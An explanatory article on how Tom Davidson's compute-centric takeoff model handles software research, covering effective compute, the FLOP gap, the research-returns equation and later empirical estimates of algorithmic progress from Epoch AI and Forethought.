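# How the compute-centric AI takeoff model treats software research

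## What is the compute-centric takeoff model, and where does software research enter it?

The compute-centric takeoff model, also called the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), is a computer simulation of how quickly artificial intelligence could go from doing a fifth of the world's mental work to doing all of it, a transition researchers call "takeoff". Tom Davidson developed the model at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and wrote a long report around it. The research centre GovAI hosted a talk on the draft in March 2023, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, and Davidson published the official summary, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, on 27 June 2023. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations. It also built a website where visitors can change the inputs, which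 it announced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Davidson's compute-centric model, the FTM, grew out of an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra known as "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the economy, partly by comparison with biological brains, and then when somebody could afford that much. Her forecast assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every two or three years until they reach a maximum, however many people work on them. In the FTM, algorithms improve faster when more software research is done, and AI systems gradually take over that research. This treatment of software research is largely why the model's forecasts are so dramatic.

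### Effective compute

Training a modern AI system takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). The raw count is a decent first measure of how big a training run is, but the same count goes further every year, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each operation. So Davidson counts in a fixed currency, the 2020-FLOP: the number of operations a developer would have needed to reach the same capabilities with the algorithms of 2020. The full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, arrives at that number by multiplying three things:

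effective compute = money spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × 2020-FLOP per FLOP

The last factor is software efficiency. It equals 2 if developers can now train a given system with half the operations they would have needed in 2020. Research on chips raises the middle factor, and bigger budgets raise the first. Because the three factors are multiplied together, doubling software efficiency increases the product as much as doubling the budget.

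This is a heavy simplification because it reduces every kind of algorithmic progress to one number. That number can't represent a discovery that lets AI do something no 2020-style training run could have done at any size. Davidson acknowledges that the framework covers only AI that comes from improving and scaling up current methods. It also leaves out data and training environments, which developers need as well as computing power.

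### From training runs to tasks

The FTM uses the effective compute of the largest training run to estimate the share of "cognitive tasks" that AI can "readily" perform. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, that includes inspecting a leak and deciding how to fix it, but not turning the wrench. The model weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from fitting the AI into their work and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

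Davidson defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that clears this bar for practically every task, whether it is one system or many working together. The *AGI training requirement* is the number of FLOP that would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, given a few years of serious effort. Davidson's median estimate is 1e36, a one followed by 36 zeros. The *Takeoff speeds report* multiplies Cotra's median for economy-transforming AI, 1e35, by ten because AGI is a higher bar. The largest training run Davidson knew of in mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, so effective compute still had to grow about 300 billion-fold to reach the median requirement.

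The FTM also has a second point on the scale, and Davidson puts AI that can perform 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP. The distance between the two points, 4 orders of magnitude, is the *effective FLOP gap*. For shares in between, the simulation extrapolates using what Davidson calls "a pretty hacky method". The choice of 20% is also fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Automating 20% of tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

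The evidence for a gap of 4 orders of magnitude is thin and conflicting. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. Davidson's impression of the two systems was that another two jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 orders of magnitude. Comparing human brains suggests a much smaller gap. A brain that is 10% bigger is associated with about 5 more IQ points. Extending that relationship to a brain ten times the size, which Davidson calls "extrapolating heroically", gives a gain of about 120 points, surely enough to get from a fifth of tasks to all of them. An AI model ten times the size might need a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be only 2 orders of magnitude.

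The problem with the brain argument is that machines' abilities are uneven. As the report points out, someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, though calculators do it easily. If AI is far better suited to some tasks than to others, it will automate the easy ones long before the rest, and the gap will be wide. But automating a fifth of somebody's job can be nearly as hard as automating all of it, which would make the gap narrow. Davidson settles on 4 orders of magnitude and considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The 4 is therefore a rough guess, since the range runs from a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred million.

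If the requirement for AGI stays at 1e36, widening the gap lowers the 20% mark, so useful AI arrives and starts speeding up research earlier. AGI therefore arrives sooner, even though takeoff lasts longer.

For AI to *automate* a task, there must be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does that task now. AI that *can perform* half of all tasks doesn't automate them if the world has only enough chips to run a single copy. Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed, the *20% to 100% interval*, is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. The interval measures what AI is able to do, and businesses may take much longer to use it.

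### Distance divided by speed

With a gap and a growth rate, the basic calculation is one line:

years to cross the gap = size of the gap ÷ growth rate of effective compute

Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In the report's worked example, spending grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and software efficiency each grow at 40%, for a total of 110%. These are continuous rates, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.1, about three, every year. Closing the example's gap of 6 orders of magnitude, a millionfold increase, then takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ 1.1, or 12.6 years, which the report rounds to 13.

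For the actual forecast, Davidson starts with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude and no help from AI. Effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so crossing the gap takes 8 years. The FTM, which models human investment more carefully and includes some extra bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years. When Davidson then lets AI do part of the work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, the estimate falls to about 5 years.

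Growth rates also change at a point Davidson calls *wake-up*, when investors and governments grasp what AI could be worth. In 2023 the world invested tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, and Davidson thought that systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions to annual output. The simulation sets wake-up at the moment when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, much more money and many more chips go into AI. Human software research grows only slightly faster, at 25% a year instead of 20%. There is a larger change in the share of the world's computing power that goes into the largest training run and into running AI systems that do research. The single switch simplifies how investors behave, and Davidson describes the investment assumptions as hacky.

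### The forecasts

A single run of the simulation with Davidson's best guess for every input gives a takeoff of about 5 years, with full automation possible in 2044. To reflect uncertainty, Epoch AI also ran it 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. The median interval from 20% to 100% in those runs is 2.9 years. It is shorter than in the best-guess run because the typical gap is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4, and because in some runs AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, a tenth take less than 0.8 years and a tenth take more than 12.5.

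The median year for full automation is 2043. The forecast is often quoted as "around 2040", which is a few years earlier than either published figure. However, letting an AI system think for longer can make up for a smaller training run, and when Davidson adds that trade-off, the best-guess date becomes about 5 years earlier, roughly 2039. The figures also changed between versions of the model. A development copy of the website, with the page *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years.

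Davidson's personal estimate has the same median as the simulation, 3 years, but a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than about 4 months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The short end allows for sudden jumps in capability, which the FTM can't represent, and the long end allows for delays in building and deploying AI. Davidson also guesses that AI would far surpass human ability within a year of AGI, mainly because software would be improving so quickly by then.

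### Two loops through software

The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, uses that to determine how many tasks AI can automate, and calculates how much research people and AI do together. This research raises software efficiency by an amount that depends on the returns to research, and the next step starts with the improved software.

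Suppose researchers double software efficiency. The same chips can then deliver a training run twice as large, measured in 2020-FLOP. A doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes around 13 doublings. But each doubling lets AI perform a few more tasks, including some in software research. As AI takes over those tasks, more research gets done and the next doubling comes sooner. This loop runs through *training*, because better software makes more capable AI.

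The other loop goes through *running* AI. A company with enough chips for 1,000 AI researchers can, after the doubling, run 2,000 on the same hardware. The extra copies can't do new kinds of work, but they do more of the work AI has already taken over, which also improves the software further. The loop works only if the new algorithm reduces the compute needed to run AI as well as to train it. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that an algorithm could do one without the other, but for simplicity it treats the two efficiency gains as a single quantity when it explains the loop.

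Hardware research has the same two loops, since cheaper chips also allow bigger training runs and more copies, and a richer economy can spend more on both. But manufacturers have to make new chips, and may have to build a factory first, whereas better software can go onto every existing chip at once. Software therefore responds fastest of the three sources of growth when AI begins to help.

According to Davidson's slide deck on the report, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, effective compute in the largest runs grew by about 1 order of magnitude a year over the previous decade, with 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better algorithms. In the deck's takeoff scenario, spending contributes 0.3, cheaper computing 0.2 and better algorithms 0.8, which raises software's share of the growth from 40% to about 60%. The split is only a sketch,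 because 0.4 a year is roughly three times the rate forecast in the report for human researchers after wake-up.

In the simulation, the loops speed up as full automation approaches. Across the 10,000 runs, the median doubling time for software efficiency is 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, 2.4 years when it is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, in the final year. Some of that speed comes from assuming that companies use each new AI system as soon as they have it. Davidson thinks this assumption is less unrealistic in AI research than elsewhere, because a lab that uses AI to improve its own algorithms has no customers to persuade and fewer regulations to satisfy.

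## How does the model turn research effort into better software?

The FTM has a single equation for software progress, which Davidson took from economists who study where productivity growth comes from. With A for software efficiency and I for the amount of research done per year, it is:

dA/dt = δ × I^λ × A^φ

The left side is how fast software efficiency is rising, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is the *parallelisation penalty*. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the amount of useful research, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. Earlier discoveries can help researchers by giving them better tools, which makes φ positive, or hinder them by using up the easy improvements, which makes it negative.

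The equation is easier to use after a little rearranging. Dividing both sides by A^φ puts software on the left and research on the right. Adding up both sides over time then gives:

A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) × δ × R

Here R is *cumulative research input*, the sum of I^λ over all the years so far. This step works only if φ is below 1, and it treats software efficiency as starting from zero in the distant past. Taking the appropriate root of both sides gives:

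A = constant × R^r, where r = 1/(1−φ)

The *returns to software research*, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative input doubles. Davidson's central value is 1.25, estimated from research on image recognition. If there is no parallelisation penalty, this means φ is 0.2.

In terms of growth rates, software efficiency grows r times as fast as cumulative input. If yearly research has been growing at a steady rate for a long time, the running total grows at a steady rate too, and the whole law fits on one line:

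growth of software efficiency = r × λ × growth of yearly research

### Why each doubling takes more work

When r is 1.25, doubling cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency. Cumulative research is all the research the field has ever done, so doubling it means doing that much again. To double software efficiency once, researchers have to multiply the total by 2^(1/r), or about 1.74. Each doubling starts from a total 1.74 times as large as the previous one did, so it takes 1.74 times as much work. The eleventh doubling takes 256 times as much work as the first.

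When economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that the same research effort produces smaller percentage improvements over time. This can happen even when past discoveries help. With φ at 0.2, doubling software efficiency makes the same team's next year of work add about 15% more in absolute terms, but because the software is now twice as good, the *percentage* improvement falls by 43%. If the number of researchers never changed, software would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

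Other fields show how much r matters. For computer chips, the *Takeoff speeds report* uses an r of 5.2, so each doubling of performance per dollar takes only 14% more work than the last. For the economy as a whole, it cites an estimate of one third, which means each doubling takes eight times as much work as the last.

### From research growth to software growth

With r at 1.25, research growth of 20% a year before wake-up gives software growth of 25%, a doubling about every 2.8 years. Research growth of 25% after wake-up gives software growth of 31%, a doubling about every 2.2 years. The 25% for research growth is a guess. Davidson set it higher than the figure for chip research because the software field is smaller and was already growing faster. Davidson would be surprised by anything below 15% or above 40%. Even with r fixed at 1.25, that range gives software growth of 19% to 50%.

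These figures refer to real research effort. If every AI researcher's salary doubled and nobody new joined the field, Davidson would count investment as unchanged.

After wake-up, software growth rises gradually from 25% toward 31%, because it depends on cumulative research, most of which happened in the slower years. If yearly research has always grown at 20%, the total at wake-up equals five years of work at the pace at that point. The table applies the equation to the years that follow, with the pace of research at wake-up set to 100.

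| Years after wake-up | Yearly pace of research | Cumulative research (λ = 1) | Growth of cumulative research (λ = 1) | Software growth (λ = 1) | Software growth (λ = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 128 | 614 | 20.9% | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 165 | 759 | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 212 | 947 | 22.4% | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 349 | 1,496 | 23.3% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
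| 10 | 1,218 | 4,973 | 24.5% | 30.6% | 29.8% |

Yearly research starts growing at 25% immediately, but after five years total research is still growing at only 23.3%. Software growth takes about 3.2 years to get halfway from the old rate to the new one. This lag matters little for software, since the two rates are only six percentage points apart. It matters much more for chips, where Davidson expects growth in yearly research to rise from about 5% to 17%. Chip progress takes more than ten years to reach its new pace.

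### What the parallelisation penalty changes

The last column of the table uses a λ of two thirds, which is roughly Davidson's best guess. At that value, doubling the researchers gives 1.59 times as much useful research. Davidson relates this value to a thought experiment in which a single AI researcher thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, and so does 1,000 years of work in a year without having to coordinate with anyone. With λ at two thirds, 1,000 people working in parallel for a year get only as much done as 100 people would if they never got in each other's way. The fast thinker therefore gets ten times as much done as the 1,000 people, which is about the advantage Davidson guesses such a speed-up would give.

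This penalty doesn't change the forecast for software under steady growth. Dividing the historical growth rate of software by that of research gives only the product r × λ, not either number separately. Lowering λ from 1 to two thirds therefore means raising r from 1.25 to about 1.88 to fit the same history, and the two changes cancel out. The value of φ also rises, from 0.2 to 0.47, so estimating how much past discoveries help from growth rates requires knowing λ.

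The two changes no longer cancel out when research growth changes. A lower λ makes useful research grow more slowly, so past work makes up a larger share of the total and new work takes longer to outweigh it. With λ at two thirds, software growth takes 4.9 years to get halfway to its new rate, 50% longer than without the penalty.

A sudden jump in the *amount* of research has a different effect. If the field doubled overnight at wake-up, it would add 200 a year instead of 100 to the existing total of 500. Software growth would immediately rise from 25% to 50%, then gradually fall towards 31%. With λ at two thirds, it would rise only to about 40%. Davidson worries that the FTM is too conservative here, at least for chips, because wake-up raises the growth rate of research spending without any one-time jump. The penalty also matters more once AI systems join the research, since they could add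 a lot of labour in a short time.

### Why this kind of growth model?

Economists call this a *semi-endogenous* growth model. Growth is "endogenous" because it comes from research inside the model. It is only "semi-endogenous" because steady growth requires research to keep growing too, which in the long run depends on something outside the model, such as population. Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 in response to earlier theories in which a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever. Those theories correspond to a φ of exactly 1 in the equation above.

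Davidson chose this model of research because it quantifies how quickly research gets harder. There is good evidence that it does get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Davidson considers most of the alternatives "pretty implausible", but claims only that the model broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws.

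The law fits the chip data in the *Takeoff speeds report* only roughly. From 1970 to 2008, cumulative research on semiconductors grew 8.5% a year and computing per dollar grew 61%, so r was about 7. From 2008 to 2018, research growth fell to 5.4%. With the same r, computing per dollar would have grown about 39% a year, but it actually grew 23%. The law explains somewhat more than half of the slowdown. Explaining the rest requires r to fall to 4.3 in the later period. The FTM lets r decline as technology approaches its limits, but an exponent that changes this much within a few decades isn't a very firm basis for extrapolation.

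Some economists object to the whole approach. In *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2007), Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt pointed out that US research growth had fallen since the 1950s without a matching fall in productivity growth, contrary to Jones's model. They preferred a theory in which a growing economy produces more and more kinds of products and spreads its researchers across them. Growth then depends on the *share* of resources that goes to research, and a constant share can sustain it indefinitely. If AI software worked like that, a larger field would bring less acceleration than Davidson expects, but progress also wouldn't fade when the field stopped growing. The objection seems weaker for software efficiency than for a national economy, because researchers who are all trying to reduce the compute needed for the same kind of training run aren't spread across millions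 of products.

Davidson's later paper with Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), derives its simulation from the same semi-endogenous model and again includes diminishing returns to parallel labour.

### The same law for chips, with delays

The FTM uses the same equation for hardware research. The r for hardware is about four times the r for software, but software still responds faster to AI because better algorithms can run on existing chips.

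Suppose the world has 100 AI chips and factories add 20 more this year. If researchers double software efficiency, all 120 chips do twice as much work, equivalent to 240 of the old ones. If they instead double the performance of new chips, only the 20 new ones benefit, and the total is equivalent to 140 old chips, 17% more than the 120 without any improvement. Better chips eventually replace the old ones, but in the FTM their stock builds up year by year, and users can add a further delay between designing a chip and starting to make it.

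Hardware researchers also need laboratories and equipment to test materials and designs. Davidson assigns 30% of hardware research to this physical capital, which AI can't replace with more cognitive work. Software research has no share for laboratories in the model, but it does have a fixed share for computing power.

### How Epoch AI rewrote the law in GATE

Epoch AI later built a broader model of AI and the economy, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The name stands for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model". It borrows the effective FLOP gap from Davidson and has a very similar law for software:

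growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ_S) × I^(λ_S)

S is software efficiency and θ (theta) corresponds to δ. The equation is Davidson's with both sides divided by S, so φ_S equals 1 minus Davidson's φ. A positive φ_S means that proportional improvements get harder to find, which can happen even if Davidson's φ is also positive. Near the software ceiling, Epoch AI slows growth directly instead of lowering r.

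The more important change is that I now measures research spending in dollars. Epoch AI keeps the model simpler by not tracking how many people or AI systems do the research. AI therefore contributes to software progress by making the economy richer, which allows more spending on research, rather than by entering the software equation as a worker. The simulation sets spending at the level an imaginary planner would choose to get the most value from consumption over time, instead of using a preset path like Davidson's 20% and 25%.

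Epoch AI's *GATE* starts with the same returns to research labour as Davidson's model, using a λ of 0.4 and a φ_S of 0.32, a ratio of 1.25. It then multiplies λ by 0.35, giving a λ_S of 0.14, because extra money brings a less than proportional increase in research labour. (A table in the paper lists the default as 0.0625, but the paper's value for θ only works out with 0.14.) With 0.14, each 1% of sustained growth in spending produces about 0.44% growth in software efficiency. Spending that grows at 25% a year would eventually give software growth of 11%, compared with 31% in the FTM. Much of that difference arises because Davidson's 25% already leaves out money that only pushes up salaries.

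Epoch AI's model also starts with faster growth in software efficiency, at 70% a year at the beginning of 2025, nearly three times Davidson's rate before wake-up. Under its equation, if spending stayed flat, growth would drop to 56% a year after efficiency doubled once, even before any slowdown from the ceiling. To keep growth at 70%, spending on software research would have to grow about fivefold every year.

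## Where does the model's figure for returns to software research come from, and has it held up?

Davidson got the figure of 1.25 for returns to software research by dividing one growth rate by another and halving the result. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls its estimates for research and investment "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and Davidson considers the data on software worse than the data on chips.

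### The 2023 calculation

For the growth of software efficiency, Davidson used *AI and Efficiency* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They worked with ImageNet, a standard test of whether a system can recognise what is in a photograph, and measured how much computing it took to train a system as good as AlexNet, the breakthrough system of 2012. As Daniel Eth and Davidson recount in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew at 52% a year. (Davidson's 2023 report describes this as the compute for *running* the system. Hernandez and Brown's figure for running was 15 months, so the slip hardly matters.)

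For the growth of research, Davidson used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the authors of papers in three subfields of machine learning. Besiroglu multiplied the number of authors in each country by the average salary of scientists there, as a rough allowance for quality, and Davidson took out inflation. From 2012 to 2020, this measure of research grew 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs, meaning data in the form of networks. ImageNet is a computer vision test, so Davidson used the 20%:

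r = 52% ÷ 20% ≈ 2.5, which halves to 1.25

The choice of subfield changes the estimate a lot. Dividing by 36% instead gives 1.44, or 0.72 after halving. Dividing by 42% gives 1.24, or 0.62 after halving. Both halved figures are below 0.8, the lower bound Davidson set for r in the simulation's random runs. The upper bound was 5, so r could be up to four times the central estimate but no more than about a third below it. With research growing at 20% a year, those bounds correspond to software growth of 16% and 100%.

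Those two lower figures aren't a fair test because they divide progress in image recognition by research on something else. Later data allow a better match for language models. Their software efficiency grew at about 104% a year between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate described below. Dividing that by Besiroglu's 36% gives 2.9, or 1.4 after halving, which is slightly higher than Davidson's figure.

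Davidson also thought the author counts probably overstated the growth of research. Someone who puts their name on a paper isn't necessarily a full-time researcher, and the salary adjustment ignores that most newcomers to a growing field are young. Another problem is that the model relates software to *cumulative* research, but Besiroglu's figures are for research per year. Suppose research in computer vision grew at 10% a year until 2012 and at 20% afterwards. The cumulative total would then have grown by an average of only 13.6% a year up to 2020, and r would be 3.8 before halving.

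None of this affects the forecast much while research keeps growing at its past rate. A lower estimate of r comes with a higher estimate of research growth, and their product is still about 26% a year. The value of r matters once research departs from that trend, as it does in the FTM when AI starts contributing.

### Was it right to halve the estimate?

Davidson halved the 2.5 to stay consistent with Bio Anchors, in which Cotra had replaced the 16-month doubling time with one of two to three years. Cotra argued that "researchers have strong feedback loops on ImageNet", where they can try an idea, look at the score and try again. Nobody can do that with a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, so Cotra expected slower progress towards it. Davidson added that people may tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. But Davidson also gave a reason not to halve the figure. Some algorithms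 save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so ImageNet could understate progress towards AGI.

Without the adjustment, r would stay at 2.5 and the model would forecast AGI about three years earlier, with a faster takeoff.

Rates of improvement vary across algorithms as much as Davidson's argument requires, so the fastest-improving algorithms are a poor guide to the rest. Forethought cites a survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), which covered many families of algorithms over several decades. On very large problems, nearly half of the families barely improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year.

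Within AI, however, most of the other tasks that people have measured have improved faster than ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown found doubling times of 4 and 6 months for translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, although from rougher data over shorter periods. This suggests that ImageNet wasn't an unusually fast case, but it doesn't rule out the selection effect, since developers were working hard on all of these tasks.

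Cotra's point about feedback has held up less well. In 2020, recognising photographs and building a general AI looked like very different projects. Developers now build general systems out of language models and can test them directly on a wide range of work. Relatedly, Eth and Davidson give the language-model data the most weight because language models are the most likely basis for AI that automates AI research. A weaker version of Cotra's worry remains, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at real work. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho thinks this problem justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since models generalise to some extent.

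The halving is also inconsistent, because Davidson lowered the output to reflect the whole field but kept the input from computer vision alone. If progress towards AGI is like the average of all areas of AI, then the growth in research input should be an average too. The mean of Besiroglu's three growth rates is about 33%, and dividing the halved figure of 26% by that gives an r of 0.8.

The adjustment was a reasonable discount for unknowns in 2023, but there was never much justification for a factor of exactly two. When Davidson and Houlden estimated r again in 2025, they made five adjustments to the raw figure but didn't include this one.

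### How fast has software improved?

Before wake-up, software efficiency in the FTM grows at 25% a year, or by a factor of 1.28. Nearly everyone who has tried to measure the real rate has found it to be much faster.

The standard reference is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to language models' scores on two standard bodies of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a continuously compounded growth rate of 104% a year, or a factor of 2.8 each year. Even the slow end of the interval, 14 months, means 59% a year, more than twice the rate in the FTM. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, a figure that *The nature of LLM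 algorithmic progress (v2)* cites alongside the 2024 estimate.

Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI shows how uncertain these numbers are. The estimates for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, have error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Each line has only a handful of models, so this method occasionally gives absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit an equation that relates compute, capability and time, and their results depend on whether the equation is right. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has also written with Ho, argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as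 nine times lower than the estimate. A correction of that size would turn a rate of 104% into about 12%, less than half the FTM's figure.

Ho nevertheless thinks that several-fold a year is about right, partly because different methods give similar results. One simple comparison uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Working back from the scores of similar models gives an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho's best guess, which also counts the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. As continuous rates, that is 230% a year, with a range from 69% to 391%. Even the low end is nearly three times what the FTM assumes.

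### What the measured gains consist of

If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't very different. The estimates of r relate the gain in efficiency to the number of researchers, so they are doubtful if most of the gain didn't come from researchers inventing better algorithms.

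One possible explanation is scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same performance in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the largest training run that Davidson knew of in 2022, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

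So the benefit of an old idea can keep growing simply because developers train bigger models. At a scale of 10^23 operations, Gundlach and colleagues' gain is 2.23-fold a year, or 80% with continuous compounding, which reaches 20,000-fold in about twelve years. If training had stayed at 3 × 10^16 operations, the gain over that period would have been 26-fold, or about 26% a year on the same basis. That is almost exactly the FTM's rate, though the agreement is probably a coincidence. The difference between the two gains shows how much of the measured progress could come from bigger computers. If bigger computers did contribute, a figure for r that credits all of the progress to research would be too high.

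That conclusion relies heavily on one set of small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 10^18 operations and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also left out better data and the later stages of training. Gundlach has pointed out that the work covers only innovations from 2012 to early 2023, and that later ones such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, also matter. The omission is substantial because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Arden Berg concluded in 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

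Better data is the other explanation, and Ho thinks it fits the past year better, since capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Developers used to train on text more or less straight from the web. They now filter it heavily and add text written by other models. They also spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. This work is research input in the FTM's sense, but counting paper authors misses most of it. If the missing input grew faster than the number of authors, the published estimates of r are too high for this reason as well.

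### Falling prices and catching up

Two other kinds of measurement give much larger numbers, and people often quote them as if they were the same thing.

The cost of running a language model of fixed ability has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, a tenfold fall each year, according to an informal analysis that Forethought cites. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for some of the fall, but Eth and Davidson thought software was probably responsible for the great majority of it. They settled on a doubling time of 6 months for software efficiency, roughly midway between 3.6 months and the 8 months from the 2024 study.

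Gundlach and colleagues later tried to separate the causes in another 2025 paper, *Price of Progress*. They looked only at open models, which any company can download and offer, so that competition would keep margins low. Then they divided out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that this left an improvement of about threefold a year, or a doubling every 7½ months. A threefold improvement is slightly less than half as many doublings as a tenfold one. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different data, but it suggests that the 6-month figure relies too heavily on prices.

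The other measurement concerns catching up. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post from December 2025, estimates that the compute needed to match a capability some earlier model already had falls 60-fold each year. Its author acknowledges that the data leave out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, but expects this to make the estimate too low. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute, but the original had to be trained first. In the FTM, software efficiency multiplies the *largest* training run, whose developers have no stronger model to copy, so a 60-fold rate for followers doesn't belong in the equation.

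### Measuring returns field by field

Besiroglu, whose author counts Davidson had used, returned to the question with Ho and Ege Erdil in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They warn against the method behind the 1.25, which divides one growth rate by the other. In their best data set, this method probably overstates the returns by a lot.

The division gives the right value of r only if the field has grown steadily for a long time. If a field stopped growing, its researchers would still improve the software every year, and dividing that improvement by zero growth would make r infinite. The method therefore overestimates r in a field whose growth has slowed and underestimates it in one whose growth has recently sped up, as computer vision's may have done around 2012.

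Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Whenever its developers propose a change, they have the new version play test games and record how much its rating improves. Because faster computers also raise the rating in a predictable way, the researchers could convert each gain into an equivalent amount of computing. They measured research input by the number of tests, which gave them a detailed record over time instead of a single average. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so values somewhat above 1 are still possible. They also couldn't rule out reverse causation, since good progress might prompt developers to run more tests.

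For four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of software progress and a count of authors. For each field, they started with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it with that one data point. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and 3.5 for SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). The 90% intervals are very wide, and the one for linear programming runs from about 0.2 to 3.1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives the chess result more weight than the rest because the data are much better. However, chess programs are very different from language models.

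The computer vision figure of 1.4 is the closest to Davidson's 1.25, but the similarity is misleading. The 1.4 rests on an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, or grew 92% a year, compared with OpenAI's 52%. Under steady growth, an r of 1.4 implies that research grew by about 66% a year, more than three times the 20% that Davidson used for the same field. A narrow count of authors in a new specialty could easily grow that much faster than a broad one. Combining the slower OpenAI rate with the faster research growth gives an r of 0.8, before any halving.

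### Forethought's broader definition

Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper for Forethought changes what r measures. In the 2023 model, software doubles when developers need half the compute to train the same system. In the 2025 paper, software doubles when improvements raise the output of AI researchers as much as running twice as many copies would. An algorithm that makes each copy smarter, as well as letting it run on less compute, therefore counts as a larger improvement.

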